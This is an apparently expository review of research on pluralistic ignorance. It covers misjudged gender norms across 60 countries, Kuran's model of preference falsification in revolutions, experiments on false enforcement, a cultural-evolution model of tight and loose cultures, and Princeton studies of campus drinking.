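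Moderate users may also leave hostile posts unanswered because they misjudge how others would react. Abumalloh and colleagues surveyed 325 social media users in the United Kingdom and 312 in the Arab Gulf states. Participants imagined an acquaintance publicly asking them to rethink a post that went against gender equality or social inclusion, and then imagined making the same request of an acquaintance. British participants expected more harm to the relationship, and less change in behaviour, when they did the correcting. Gulf participants expected the other person to be more hurt than they would be themselves, though less consistently. These expected differences may be partly accurate, because the researchers admitted only people who agreed with six statements supporting equality and inclusion, but did not specify that the imagined acquaintances shared those views. People who believe in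 equality may well take this sort of correction better than people who do not.

There is stronger evidence about what platforms show users than about what users conclude from it. Users may know that the people who post most are unusual. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people differently ranked feeds and then ask them what other users think. The causes of the climate gap are uncertain for a similar reason. Miller thinks the prominence of climate change deniers in the media is an important cause, but *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* describes its investigation of possible sources as initial and calls for experiments.

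Social media can also reveal opinions that people have kept to themselves. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues that social media helped protesters in Egypt in 2011 and Turkey in 2013 discover how many others shared their discontent.

### Stereotypes, and the pull towards the middle

When people have little to observe, they have to guess what others think from general ideas about what men, women or the public are like. Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues studied such guesses in *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (2023, revised January 2026), which covers 60 countries with 85 per cent of the world's population. Gallup interviewed 66,214 people between September 2020 and February 2021. A random half said whether they agreed that women should have the freedom to work outside the home. The other half said whether they agreed that the government and companies should give priority to women when hiring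 for leadership positions, a policy the researchers call affirmative action. Respondents then guessed how many of 100 random men and how many of 100 random women in their country would agree with the statement they had been given.

Averaged across countries, 91 per cent supported women's freedom to work, but the average guess was 71 per cent. People underestimated support in every country. The average underestimate was 29 points for men's support and 13 points for women's. Women were about 6 points more supportive than men, but respondents believed the difference was about 22 points.

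The results for affirmative action were different. In many of the less gender-equal countries, where most people favoured it, respondents underestimated support. In the most gender-equal countries, where it was often unpopular, they overestimated support, mainly because they thought more women supported it than actually did. In Poland, respondents overestimated women's support by 33 points. Respondents overestimated overall support in 20 countries.

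This reversal counts against the idea that people simply think the rest of the public is more sexist than it is. It would be expected if guesses drift towards the middle. In India, 94 per cent supported affirmative action and the average guess was 63 per cent. In the Czech Republic, 28 per cent supported it and the average guess was 47 per cent. The guesses in the two countries were much closer together than the actual levels of support.

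The researchers built a model to separate the possible causes. Without its smaller terms, it is

belief about a group = true support + λ × (50 − true support) + stereotype + false consensus

The second term, called *minority overweighting*, raises guesses about unpopular views and lowers guesses about popular ones. Its strength is measured by λ, which is 0 if there is no effect and 1 if people ignore the true figure. The estimated λ is 0.44 for freedom to work and 0.81 for affirmative action. The stereotype term lowers guesses about men's support and raises guesses about women's. By these estimates, even in a country where men and women agreed, people would expect support among women to be 18 points higher than among men for freedom to work, and 24 points higher for affirmative action.

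They then removed each cause from the model to see how much of the gap remained. The table shows the results, in percentage points, for freedom to work in the least gender-equal third of countries.

| | Gap about men | Gap about women | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | −26 | −12 | −19 |
| Full model | −26 | −10 | −18 |
| Without minority overweighting | −14 | +7 | −3 |
| Without stereotyping | −15 | −21 | −18 |
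| Without either | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Stereotyping has almost no effect on the average gap, because it makes people too pessimistic about men's support and too optimistic about women's. Minority overweighting accounts for most of the gap. False consensus narrows it, since most people support women's freedom to work and assume that others agree with them. Without false consensus, the model's average gap would grow from −18 to −22. Bursztyn and colleagues also considered whether people believe what suits them (employed women, for example, might like to think that others approve of their working), but found no consistent pattern.

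The researchers fitted the model to 30 of the countries and used it to predict the gaps in the other 30. Nearly all of the predictions fell within the margin of error, except those for freedom to work in the most gender-equal countries. This suggests that the gaps come from something the countries have in common rather than from 60 separate national histories.

"Minority overweighting" describes a pattern that could have several causes. Its formula is the same as the one for hedging towards 50, with λ as the weight on the starting guess. The pattern would appear if unsure people hedged, or if people heard too much from a vocal minority or from journalists who give both sides equal time. Bursztyn and colleagues mention all these explanations but cannot tell them apart with their data. Hedging would explain why λ is larger for affirmative action if people have less idea what others think about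 leadership hiring than about whether women may work. Hedging alone could also make people underestimate support for women's work in every country, because a majority supported it in each of the 60 countries.

People may also misjudge others' views because their impressions are out of date. Support for women working may have risen, and support for affirmative action in gender-equal countries may have fallen, without people noticing. No earlier global figures exist to check this. When the researchers repeated the affirmative action survey in the United States in 2023, support had not changed since 2020.

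### What better information would correct

Whether more contact with other people corrects the mistake depends on what caused it. If an employee was misled because she always ate lunch with the same five enthusiasts for late evenings, eating with 50 colleagues picked at random will show her the truth. More lunches with people she already knows won't remove the majority illusion, because well-connected people will still be over-represented among them. And if all 50 colleagues pretend to like the custom, each lunch will make her more confident in her mistaken belief, and only answers that people give in private can correct it.

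Time and conversation seem to correct these misjudgments in some cases. Léïla Eisner and colleagues reported in 2020 that people in Switzerland misjudged one another's views on parenting by female couples, a new controversy, but not on working mothers, an old one. This fits the idea that people gradually learn where others stand, although the two subjects differ in more than how long they have been debated. Time alone may do little when people rarely discuss a subject, as is the case with women's work among Saudi men. In an emergency or a lecture, people may learn what others think too late for it to matter.

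Errors that come from hedging and stereotypes should be the easiest to correct with accurate figures, because people hedge and rely on stereotypes when they don't know the answer. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with 501 people in Texas, who overestimated American women's support for affirmative action and underestimated men's. The researchers told some of them the true national figures, 38 per cent for men and 45 per cent for women, and then asked everyone about Texas. Participants who hadn't seen the figures guessed that 19 per cent of Texan men and 53 per cent of Texan women were in favour. Those who had seen them guessed 27 and 44 per cent, which was closer to the 28 and 47 per cent that the researchers measured among the participants.

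The national figures also led participants to raise their estimates of support among male co-workers by 8 points and lower their estimates for female co-workers by 6. Nobody surveyed the co-workers, so the new estimates may have been no more accurate than the old ones. But people who already knew their colleagues' views would have had little reason to change their estimates after seeing a national average.

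## Why people follow and enforce a norm they privately reject

A false belief about what others think changes how a person acts only if it changes what she expects to lose by acting that way. In the team of 15, three people like staying late and would disapprove of anyone who left on time. Suppose that one of the other 12 would gain 0.3 from leaving at half past five, but expects to lose an amount equal to the share of the team she believes would disapprove. She believes that 60 per cent would, so she expects a net result of 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 and stays. The true share is 20 per cent. If she knew this, she would expect 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and go home.

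Her mistake keeps her at her desk because the value she places on leaving, 0.3, lies between the true figure and her guess. If she lowered her guess from 60 to 40 per cent, she would be much closer to the truth but would still stay. Whether or not they shared her mistake, a colleague who valued leaving at 0.7 would go home and one who valued it at 0.1 would stay. The size of a perception gap is therefore a poor guide to how much behaviour it accounts for, which also depends on how many people's thresholds fall inside it.

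### From one person to a hundred

She can't survey her colleagues, so she judges what they think from what they do, and her own decision becomes evidence for everyone else. In the office of 100, suppose everyone takes the share of people still at their desks as the share who would disapprove of leaving. Someone who values leaving at 0.3 will go home when more than 70 people have left. The more someone values leaving, the fewer people need to have left first.

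Suppose that in an office of 100 people, one person leaves on time whatever the others do. A second will leave once one person has, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for the other 99. Each departure prompts the next, and before long everyone goes home at half past five. Now suppose that the second person needs two people to leave first instead of one. The first person leaves, nobody follows, and the other 99 stay late.

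These two offices would look almost identical in a confidential survey, since only one person's attitude differs, and only slightly. But someone who counted occupied desks would conclude that one office was devoted to the custom and the other had no interest in it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of threshold model in 1978.

### Why a hated government can look secure

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used similar reasoning to explain why some revolutions surprise nearly everyone, including the people who lead them. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was directing the opposition from abroad, told close associates that the Shah would put down the unrest. Kuran argued that people who dislike a government hide their dislike while the opposition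 looks weak, which keeps the opposition looking weak.

In Kuran's model, each person publicly takes whichever side gives the higher total of two things:

utility = reputation + integrity

Reputation covers the rewards and punishments for taking a side, and a side becomes more rewarding to join as it grows. Integrity is the satisfaction of saying what one thinks, and it shrinks as a person's public position moves away from her private one. Her view of which government would be better affects her choice only through integrity, because one person's support hardly changes who wins. Each person therefore has a tipping point, the size the public opposition must reach before she would join it. People who like the government least have the lowest tipping points.

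In one of Kuran's examples, opposition can settle at either 0 or 100 per cent, with a tipping point at 20. If people expect no opposition, nobody joins, and the expectation proves right. If they expect 10 per cent, fewer than 10 per cent join, and the opposition shrinks back to nothing. If they expect 25 per cent, more than 25 per cent join, and it grows until everyone has joined. In another example, the tipping point is 50 per cent, and opposition that passes it settles at 80. Both societies look calm beforehand, though the first is much closer to revolution.

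Discontent alone does not start a revolution. Kuran describes a case in which a fifth of the population privately favours the opposition as strongly as possible, yet nobody supports it openly because the first to speak would lose more in reputation than they gained in integrity. A sudden change in expectations can't start a revolution either if private support for change is too low to keep it going. Both are necessary, and outsiders can't observe private discontent.

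People in this model correctly expect no public opposition, so it is not obvious what they are wrong about. Because their rewards depend on what others do in public, someone could know that most of the country privately hates the government and still have good reason to cheer for it. This knowledge would help her only if she took it as a sign that others were about to speak out. She has more reason to expect that if the extent of private opposition is *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *Social conformity under evolving private preferences* (Duffy and Lafky, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which groups kept conforming to an old majority opinion after most members had privately switched to the other side.

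Kuran's theory itself implies that it is hard to check against history. People who hid their opposition to the old government leave little record of it, and people who liked that government have good reason to hide this under the new one. Testimony gathered after a revolution will therefore exaggerate how unpopular the old government was.

### Punishing people one agrees with

Fear of disapproval explains why people obey an unwanted norm, but not why they punish others for breaking it. In *The Emperor's Dilemma*, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) suggested that they do it to look sincere. True believers despise people who conform only to win approval, so pretenders worry about being exposed, and criticising a rule-breaker is an easy way to seem genuine. Sociologists call this *false enforcement*.

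Centola and colleagues simulated 1,000 people on a grid, each with eight neighbours. A few were true believers, who always followed the norm. The rest privately opposed it, with a strength of conviction somewhere between 0 and 0.38. An opponent follows the norm if

share of neighbours enforcing it − share enforcing the opposite > her conviction

She also enforces it if the difference exceeds her conviction by a further 0.125, which represents the burden of enforcing and equals one neighbour in eight. A true believer enforces the norm only while more than one neighbour in eight is breaking it. At the start, everyone acts on their private view and nobody enforces anything.

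Five true believers could make all 995 opponents comply if they lived close together, but had no effect when scattered. An opponent with three true believers among eight neighbours faces pressure of 3/8, or 0.375. Subtracting 0.125 for the burden of enforcing leaves 0.25, which is enough to turn about two-thirds of opponents into enforcers. These new enforcers add to the pressure on their own neighbours, who then start enforcing too. Eventually the true believers see only compliance and stop enforcing, while the opponents continue to police one another. Adding an equal number of opponents with unshakeable convictions did not prevent this.

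The result depended on people seeing only their neighbours. When everyone could see everyone, true believers had to make up about a third of the population to have much effect. When Centola and colleagues replaced more than a tenth of the local ties with ties to random people, the norm never spread, because people then had a more representative view of the population. But real neighbours, unlike the simulated ones, can also confide in each other. In his study of vegetarian residences, Kitts found that close local ties made people's impressions of the norm more accurate, because residents admitted to their friends that they broke the rules.

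Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, looked for false enforcement in real people. They gave students three samples of non-alcoholic wine from the same bottle, but added vinegar to the third. Each student saw computer-generated ratings presented as those of four other tasters. All four praised the first wine and marked down the second, though the two were identical. After the student rated the wines, a fifth invented taster disagreed with the group and rated the first two equally. Of the 51 students whose results were kept, 27 followed the group in rating the second wine below the first.

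The students then graded one another's skill as tasters. A random half expected the group to see their grades, and the other half graded anonymously. Students who had gone along with the group graded the dissenter lower than the other tasters when they expected the group to see their grades, but higher when they graded anonymously. Students who had not gone along favoured the dissenter in both conditions.

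Some of the 27 may have sincerely preferred the first wine, since 11 other students disagreed with the group and rated the second one higher, although the wine itself gave them no better reason to. But sincere opinions should have produced the same grades in public and in private. A larger worry is that the result is fragile, because it rests on so few conformers, divided between two conditions.

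A second experiment with 76 students produced a similar pattern. The students read a deliberately meaningless passage by the physicist Alan Sokal, which the researchers attributed to a Harvard philosopher. Students who graded it privately gave it an average between a C and a D, while those who graded it publicly, after four invented readers had praised it, gave it about a B minus. Students who praised the passage then marked down a lone critic in public, but in private they graded the critic about the same as everyone else.

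False enforcement also seems to fool people. In a third experiment, 45 students read about someone who had praised the same passage in a group discussion, and guessed how that person had privately rated it beforehand. Their guesses averaged 7.7 out of 10 if the person had given a critic of the passage a low mark for competence, and 6.3 if the person had marked everyone equally. People who privately reject a norm but punish dissent therefore make the norm look more widely supported, as well as adding to the pressure to conform.

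However, students in these experiments had to grade each other and had nothing to lose by doing so. *Faking It Is Hard to Do* (Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, 2017) argues that this matters because in ordinary life a person who says nothing can claim not to have noticed the offence, so onlookers may wonder why someone chose to speak up. In the paper's online experiments about students discussing alcohol, enforcers aroused suspicion when they spoke up unprompted in a setting where people feared being accused of secretly breaking the norm. If pretenders foresee this suspicion, they may keep quiet, and groups may punish less than the simulation implies.

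People also seem to need some doubt about their own judgement before mild pressure will move them. In a pilot version of the wine experiment, the invented tasters praised the wine with vinegar in it, and the 18 participants disagreed with them. There is also little evidence of false enforcement from outside the laboratory. Merdes (2017), in *Growing Unpopular Norms*, reviewed studies of pluralistic ignorance among students, prison guards and white Americans and found none, though those studies mostly measured opinions and would probably have missed it.

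False enforcement can keep people following a norm even after they learn that few others support it. In the team of 15, three people privately disapprove of leaving on time. Suppose that six others would criticise anyone who did, in order to look keen. A colleague who left on time would then face criticism from nine people, or 60 per cent of the team. Even if she learned that only three of them really liked the custom, she would still have good reason to stay.

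### How conformity cuts off information

People who conform also deprive one another of evidence that might correct their mistaken beliefs. *Conformity Concerns* (Orzach, 2024) models people who act one after another and are unsure about two things, such as how harmful a drug is and how much their peers like it. At first, when someone makes an unusual choice, the others can't tell whether she has unusual tastes or knows something about the drug. As the group becomes more certain about the drug, unusual tastes become the more likely explanation, so an unusual choice damages her reputation more.

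If people care enough about fitting in, they eventually all do the same thing, whatever they privately know or want. Nobody can then learn from others' conduct, so mistakes about the drug and about each other can last indefinitely. Orzach shows that better information about the drug may then not change what people do, because they are choosing what will look normal. Information about their peers' tastes sometimes can.

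Simpler, earlier models reach a similar conclusion. In one by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, a few trendsetters follow their own preferences and everyone else copies the apparent majority, so unrepresentative trendsetters can lead a group to a choice that most members dislike. Fernández-Duque's 2022 model also has people speak in turn, and accounts for group size. Merdes simulated a network that grows as people join, and found that the perceived norm drifted away from the average preference and lagged behind when preferences changed. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports that even simulated groups of language models underestimate private opposition after a discussion in which members conform.

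In most of these models, private attitudes are fixed or change only because of outside influences. But people who follow a custom for years may come to like it.

### A model in which attitudes change too

Gavrilets, Karle and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, let conduct, attitudes and beliefs about others all affect one another. People choose between an old norm and a new one, which in the office would be staying until seven and leaving at half past five. Each person has a private attitude *y*, which runs from −1 (strongly for the old norm) to 1 (strongly for the new one). She also has a belief about others, *ỹ*, which is her estimate of the group's average attitude on the same scale. She can publicly back the new norm (*x* = 1), back the old one (*x* = −1) or stay silent (*x* = 0), and she chooses whichever gives the highest value of

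*u* = *bx* − *c*|*x*| + *k*₁*yx* + *k*₂*ỹx*

Here *b* is what she gains by backing the new norm or loses by backing the old one, and *c* is what she loses by taking any public stand. The third term, weighted by *k*₁, is positive when she acts in line with her own attitude and negative when she acts against it. The fourth term, weighted by *k*₂, works the same way for what she believes others think. Silence is always worth 0.

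Suppose *b* = *c* = 0.2, *k*₁ = 0.5 and *k*₂ = 1, and she mildly prefers the new norm (*y* = 0.4). The table shows what each choice is worth to her, depending on what she believes about the office.

| Her belief about others (*ỹ*) | Backing the new norm | Silence | Backing the old norm | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | Old norm |
| −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | Silence |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | −1.0 | New norm |

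She defends the old custom, which she dislikes, if she thinks the office strongly favours it, and argues for change if she thinks the others feel as she does. If her estimate of the office's opinion falls between −0.6 and −0.2, she says nothing. Partly correcting her mistake could therefore stop her defending the custom without leading her to oppose it openly.

After each round of choices, people revise their attitudes and beliefs by two rules:

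new *y* = *y* + α₁(*x* − *y*) + β₁|*x̄*|(*x̄* − *y*) + γ₁*b*

new *ỹ* = *ỹ* + α₂(*y* − *ỹ*) + β₂(*x̄* − *ỹ*) + γ₂*b*

In these rules, *x̄* is the average public stance of everyone who takes one. A person's attitude moves towards her own conduct, because acting against one's views is uncomfortable (psychologists call this cognitive dissonance). It also moves towards other people's conduct, and towards the new norm if that norm brings a benefit. Her belief about what others think moves towards her own attitude, because people assume others are like them, and towards what she sees others do. The benefit also raises this belief, because she expects others to notice the benefit. The Greek letters set the strength of each effect.

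Take the first row of the table, where she backs the old norm, and suppose that *x̄* is also −0.8. If γ₂ is 0.05 and the other five strengths are 0.1, one round gives

new *y* = 0.4 − 0.14 − 0.096 + 0.02 = 0.184

new *ỹ* = −0.8 + 0.12 + 0 + 0.01 = −0.67

Her belief has moved a little towards her attitude, but her attitude has moved further towards the old norm. If other people's conduct stays the same, she will privately prefer the old norm after two more rounds. Eventually her attitude settles near −0.8 and her belief near −0.75, so the two almost match. She no longer feels at odds with other people, mostly because she now favours the old norm herself.

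Gavrilets and colleagues simulated 10,000 such people. At the start, people's beliefs about others' attitudes are accurate on average, and the old norm's lead over the new one ranges from none to strong. When the new norm offers a benefit, private attitudes shift towards it faster than beliefs about others do, and pluralistic ignorance appears.

This can happen even if nobody lies or stays silent. Someone whose attitude moves from −0.6 to −0.2 still prefers the old norm and can honestly say so. Her colleagues therefore see no change. If many people move this far, the average attitude changes a great deal but public opinion appears unchanged. The first people to switch sides are too few to alter the overall impression, and they only partly assume that others have changed as they have. The gap grows, peaks and then shrinks as more people switch. By the end of the longest runs, after 25,000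 rounds, both the gap and preference falsification have disappeared.

The population kept the old norm for good if people had held it deeply or if the new norm's benefit was small. In cases between this and full adoption of the new norm, the two coexisted.

### Tight and loose cultures

Michele Gelfand, one of the three researchers, has long studied *tight* cultures, which have strict norms and punish deviance, and *loose* ones, which tolerate it. Japan and Singapore are tight, for example, and Brazil and Spain are loose. In the model, people in tight cultures give more weight to what they believe others think and less to their own attitudes. They also learn less from other people's conduct, because they know it may be insincere, and are less swayed by the new norm's benefit.

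In loose cultures, the gap rises quickly to a high peak and then falls, while in tight cultures it is smaller but lasts longer. Behavior also changes faster at first in loose cultures, especially if the old norm was weak. But when the new norm brings a benefit, more people eventually adopt it in tight cultures, because those who would have resisted it conform to the majority, whereas in loose cultures people with strong convictions keep resisting.

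In loose cultures, Gavrilets and colleagues recommend advertising the new norm's benefits and publishing accurate polls, so that people's beliefs about what others think keep up with actual attitudes. In tight cultures, they recommend making it safer to speak, for example through anonymity or legal protection.

A survey of 55 countries found more pluralistic ignorance about climate change in looser cultures. Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that the survey may have taken place when pluralistic ignorance in loose cultures was near its peak. That is possible, but the model could equally explain the opposite finding if loose cultures had been surveyed after their peak and tight ones during theirs. In a simplified version with fixed attitudes, tight cultures have more pluralistic ignorance. A single survey therefore can't do much to confirm or refute the model.

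### When the mistake disappears and the norm stays

If the model is right, misperception is only part of what keeps an old norm going. A traditionalist in a loose culture might have *y* = −0.8, *k*₁ = 1 and *k*₂ = 0.2, with *b* and *c* still at 0.2. If she correctly believes that the average attitude has moved to 0.5, backing the old norm is worth −0.4 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.3 to her. She keeps backing it even though she knows most people disagree with her, because she gives their views little weight.

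In a tight culture, the old norm can survive because people who follow it for the sake of others gradually come to approve of it. A survey taken at that point would find a popular norm and no perception gap, and it would be fair to conclude that nobody was following a norm they rejected. But many people might have rejected it earlier if they had known how many others wanted to. The mistaken belief that others supported the norm can therefore help create real support for it.

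Centola and colleagues found that the same kind of conversion could destroy a norm. In one version of their simulation, people who had falsely enforced the norm for long enough began to believe in it. By step 80, everyone except the original true believers was enforcing it. The weakest opponents converted first and stopped punishing others because they no longer needed to prove their sincerity. With less pressure on them, the remaining opponents stopped too. Compliance collapsed around step 560, and by step 600 two-thirds of the population was refusing to follow the norm.

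The models disagree because they make different assumptions about what people respond to. Gavrilets and colleagues assume that people respond to what they believe others think, so each convert strengthens the norm. Centola and colleagues assume that people respond to punishment, so each convert who stops punishing weakens it. The second account seems closer to an office where people stay late to avoid sour looks from colleagues who are themselves pretending. The first seems closer if people stay because they would feel they were letting the others down. Neither group tested its account against the history of a real norm.

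### What the newer model takes for granted

Gavrilets and colleagues used no data. Researchers have tested related models in behavioural experiments, but the links between a culture's tightness and the model's weights are assumptions drawn from theory. The model also assumes that speaking out is equally hard in tight and loose cultures, though Gavrilets and colleagues accept that it is probably harder in tight ones.

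In the main version of the model, the gap eventually vanishes, but this depends on everyone seeing how the whole population behaves. That assumption leaves out the majority illusion and the loud minorities that mislead real groups. When Gavrilets and colleagues modelled networks of contacts instead, local pluralistic ignorance could persist. The main version does make silence misleading, because *x̄* counts only people who take a public stand. If one person in 100 defends the old norm and the other 99 say nothing, *x̄* is −1 and everyone updates their beliefs as if support were unanimous, although real people may well notice the silence.

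Adding the four terms of the utility formula also implies that enough approval can make up for any amount of discomfort at acting against one's views. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto-Improvement-Driven Opinion Dynamics Explaining the Emergence of Pluralistic Ignorance*, reject this assumption. In their model, people change their stated opinion only if the change reduces social pressure or inner conflict without making the other worse. A group can still end up agreeing on something that all its members know to be untrue, so pluralistic ignorance does not depend on approval making up for discomfort.

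Another difficulty is that a round has no fixed length in real time. Gavrilets and colleagues estimate that 500 rounds might represent 50 to 100 days for a habit such as recycling, where people make several decisions a day, but 10 to 40 years for attitudes to abortion. With so wide a range, almost any gap could be temporary and still closing.

They also argue that the model explains why people in the 60-country study underestimated support for affirmative action in some countries and overestimated it in others. But the same pattern would appear without any change in attitudes if people hedged their guesses towards the middle. American support also held steady between 2020 and 2023, so there was no change during that period for beliefs to lag behind.

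Tracking private attitudes and beliefs about others in the same population over time would give better evidence. Merdes describes one such study, by Shamir and Shamir, of Israel before its 1992 election. Israelis became privately more willing to return territory, but their impression of public opinion hardly changed, roughly as we would expect if beliefs about others lag behind private attitudes. That impression shifted after the election, when voters removed the government by secret ballot and everyone learned at once how others had voted. The model includes no such event, because people in it learn about each other only from public behavior.

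## Campus drinking

Student drinking is the behaviour researchers have tried hardest to change by correcting a false belief about others. Their trials grew out of surveys at American colleges in the 1980s and early 1990s. The best known survey was at Princeton University.

### Four studies at Princeton

Alcohol was central to social life at Princeton. Most older undergraduates belonged to eating clubs that served it free from Thursday to Saturday, and alumni drank with their classmates at reunions. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller suspected that many students had private doubts about the drinking, perhaps after looking after a drunk roommate, but hid them to fit in. They published four studies of the question in 1993. *The Effects of the Outdoor Action Frosh Trip on Freshmen's Adaptation* (Wardwell, 1999), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes each of them.

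In the first study, students from all four years rated how comfortable they felt with drinking habits at Princeton, and how comfortable the average undergraduate felt. They rated themselves as much less comfortable than the average student. As a group they must have been wrong, because the average student's comfort is the average of everyone's own. They also underestimated how much other students' views varied, and so exaggerated how uniform support for drinking was as well as how strong it was, which Allport had called the illusion of universality.

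This result may have arisen because students always answered the question about themselves first, or because "the average student" is a vague figure. In their second study, Prentice and Miller varied the order of the questions and asked about students' friends. Students still thought they were less comfortable with drinking than others were.

The result about friends is harder to interpret than the one about the average student, because Prentice and Miller compared students' ratings of themselves with their ratings of their friends, without checking the friends' own answers. Sociable students are over-represented among other people's friends, as in the majority illusion. If they are also more comfortable with drinking, a typical student's friends will be more comfortable than she is, and some of the difference she reports will be real.

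The third study followed second-year students from September to December. Prentice and Miller chose these students because they already knew what was socially acceptable at Princeton but had not settled into drinking habits. Over the term, men's attitudes moved towards what they wrongly took to be the norm, but women's did not. Wardwell adds that the men's drinking moved the same way and that the women came to feel more alienated, but Prentice and Miller mention neither in their own summary.

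The fourth study concerned a new ban on beer kegs. Students thought the average student disliked the ban more than they did. Those who felt out of step in this way offered less help with a protest, measured by the signatures they would collect and the hours they would spend planning it. They also expected to attend fewer reunions and were less likely to expect to donate to the university.

Prentice and Miller took the last two answers as signs of alienation from Princeton. The students were less unusual than they thought, so any alienation caused by feeling unusual was needless. But the finding is a correlation. Someone who already feels detached from the university may assume that other students are unlike her, and may skip reunions for reasons unrelated to drinking.

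### How much others drink, and how much they approve

A student can overestimate how much her peers approve of drinking, which is pluralistic ignorance, or how much they drink, which is a mistake about the descriptive norm. Researchers have found both mistakes on American campuses, but accounts of the subject often treat them as one.

H. Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz reported in 1986, seven years before the Princeton paper, that students overestimated how much their peers approved of drinking. They showed students at one college five statements about drinking and asked which best matched their own view and which best matched "the general campus attitude". Almost two-thirds chose a moderate statement for themselves, that an occasional "drunk" is fine if it doesn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20 per cent chose either of the two more permissive statements for themselves,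 but more than 60 per cent thought one of those two represented the campus.

Students in this survey did not guess a percentage, so it does not yield a perception gap in the strict sense. The error is still fairly clear, because a solid majority held the moderate view and most students thought the campus attitude was much more permissive. However, some students may have taken "the general campus attitude" to mean the culture on display at parties, not the private views of the people there, and they could be right that this culture is permissive. *Social Norms and the Prevention of Alcohol Misuse in Collegiate Contexts* (Perkins, 2002) reports that similar surveys at the same college gave similar results for several years.

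Most of the evidence about how much students drink came later. Perkins describes a 1999 study of 100 colleges and universities. At every one, most students thought their peers drank much more often than those peers reported. Some of this difference may come from students under-reporting their own drinking, but there are also good reasons to expect that students overestimate how much their peers drink. Drunk students are easy to notice, and people who see them may assume they drink like that regularly.

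Heavy drinkers are also unusually well connected. In a national survey that Perkins cites, students were more likely to drink heavily if they had at least five close friends at college, socialised for more than two hours a day, or lived in a fraternity or sorority. Among college athletes, male team leaders drank more than their team-mates. These are the conditions for the majority illusion, in which a behaviour seems more common than it is because well-connected people do it.

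Students may know how much their friends drink but still misjudge how their friends feel about drinking. *Using social network analysis to examine alcohol use among adults*, a review, summarises a 2017 study by Kenney and colleagues of 108 students living on a campus in the north-eastern United States. The students accurately judged how much the friends they named drank, but overestimated drinking among the other people in their hall. At Princeton, students seemed to misjudge even their friends' comfort with drinking. The two campuses may simply differ, but the findings make sense together, because students can see how much a friend drinks much more easily than they can detect the friend's misgivings.

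### An hour's discussion in the first week

In *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (1998), Schroeder and Prentice tested whether students would drink less if they learned that they had misjudged how much their peers approved of drinking. During their first week of classes, 452 new Princeton students attended one-hour sessions with the people they lived alongside. Each group watched a seven-minute video of social scenes involving alcohol, then had a 20-minute discussion led by an older student.

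The sessions differed only in topic. In the "peer-oriented" sessions, attended by 235 students, the leader explained that students tend to think others are more comfortable with campus drinking than they are themselves. The group then discussed how this mistake might arise and how it might affect social life. The other 217 students discussed how to make responsible personal decisions about alcohol, as in many existing programmes.

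Four to six months later, 143 of the students filled in what they thought was an unrelated survey. Those from the peer-oriented sessions reported an average of 3.10 drinks a week, 39 per cent fewer than the 5.05 reported by the others. About a fifth of each group had not drunk at all that term, so the difference came from drinkers drinking less rather than from more people abstaining.

This is a surprisingly large effect for an hour's conversation, and the true effect is probably smaller. The result only just reached statistical significance, and drinking varied so widely that a few heavy drinkers could shift either average. A rough calculation from the reported figures gives a margin of error from almost no difference to nearly four drinks. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation treats the students as independent, although they were assigned in groups that lived, and presumably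 drank, together.

The design had other weaknesses. Schroeder and Prentice call the assignment random in one place but say elsewhere that they assigned groups "systematically" so that both kinds of session took place every night and in every participating residential college. They reached only a third of the original students because they had to stop when the student newspaper wrote about the project, though the students they reached resembled the rest in their comfort with drinking and their social anxiety. University officials would not allow a group with no session, so the difference between the groups could have arisen because the decision-making session increased drinking rather than because the peer-oriented session reduced it, though this seems less likely.

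Schroeder and Prentice considered two ways the peer-oriented session could reduce drinking. Students might conclude that their peers approved of less drinking than they had thought, and aim for that lower level. Or they might not change their view of what the average student thought, but feel less pressure to match it because they had learned that support for drinking was not unanimous.

A student's belief about how comfortable the average student is with drinking is different from her belief about how much students vary. Suppose a first-year student puts the average at 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 11. If she thinks everyone is between 7 and 8, she will expect to be alone in turning down a drink. If she thinks students range from 4 to 11, she will expect some sympathy, even though the average is the same.

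To test the first explanation, Schroeder and Prentice asked students to rate their own comfort and the average student's on that scale, before the session and again at the follow-up.

| | Own comfort, September | Average student, September | Own comfort, follow-up | Average student, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 6.76 | 7.63 | 7.08 | 7.54 |
| Men | 7.15 | 7.87 | 7.05 | 7.12 |

The ratings changed in much the same way whichever session students had attended, so lower estimates of what others approved of cannot explain why one group drank less. Men in both groups almost closed the gap by lowering their estimates of the average student, whereas men in the 1993 study had closed it by changing their own attitudes. Schroeder and Prentice suggest that first-year students based their estimates on less experience and so revised them more easily, or that several years of university warnings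 about alcohol had begun to have an effect. Whatever the reason, the finding that men privately come to accept a false norm needs more evidence before it can be relied on.

The table also shows that these students were, on average, mildly comfortable with campus drinking. They rated their own comfort at about 7, just above the scale's midpoint of 6, and thought that others were somewhat more comfortable. This is very different from a campus where everyone secretly disapproves.

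To test the second explanation, Schroeder and Prentice used a questionnaire to measure how much students feared disapproval. Among those who had discussed personal decisions, less fearful students drank less the more they felt out of step with the average student. Fearful students drank more than average whether or not they felt out of step. After the peer-oriented session, fearful students showed the same pattern as everyone else. Hearing that other people had doubts seems to have made the students who most feared disapproval feel less need to drink.

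The data fit this account but do not establish it. The key result is an interaction between three variables in a sample of 143, and it only narrowly reached statistical significance. The most direct test would have been to ask students how much they thought their peers' views varied, as Prentice and Miller did in 1993, but the follow-up did not include this question.

### Posters and personal feedback

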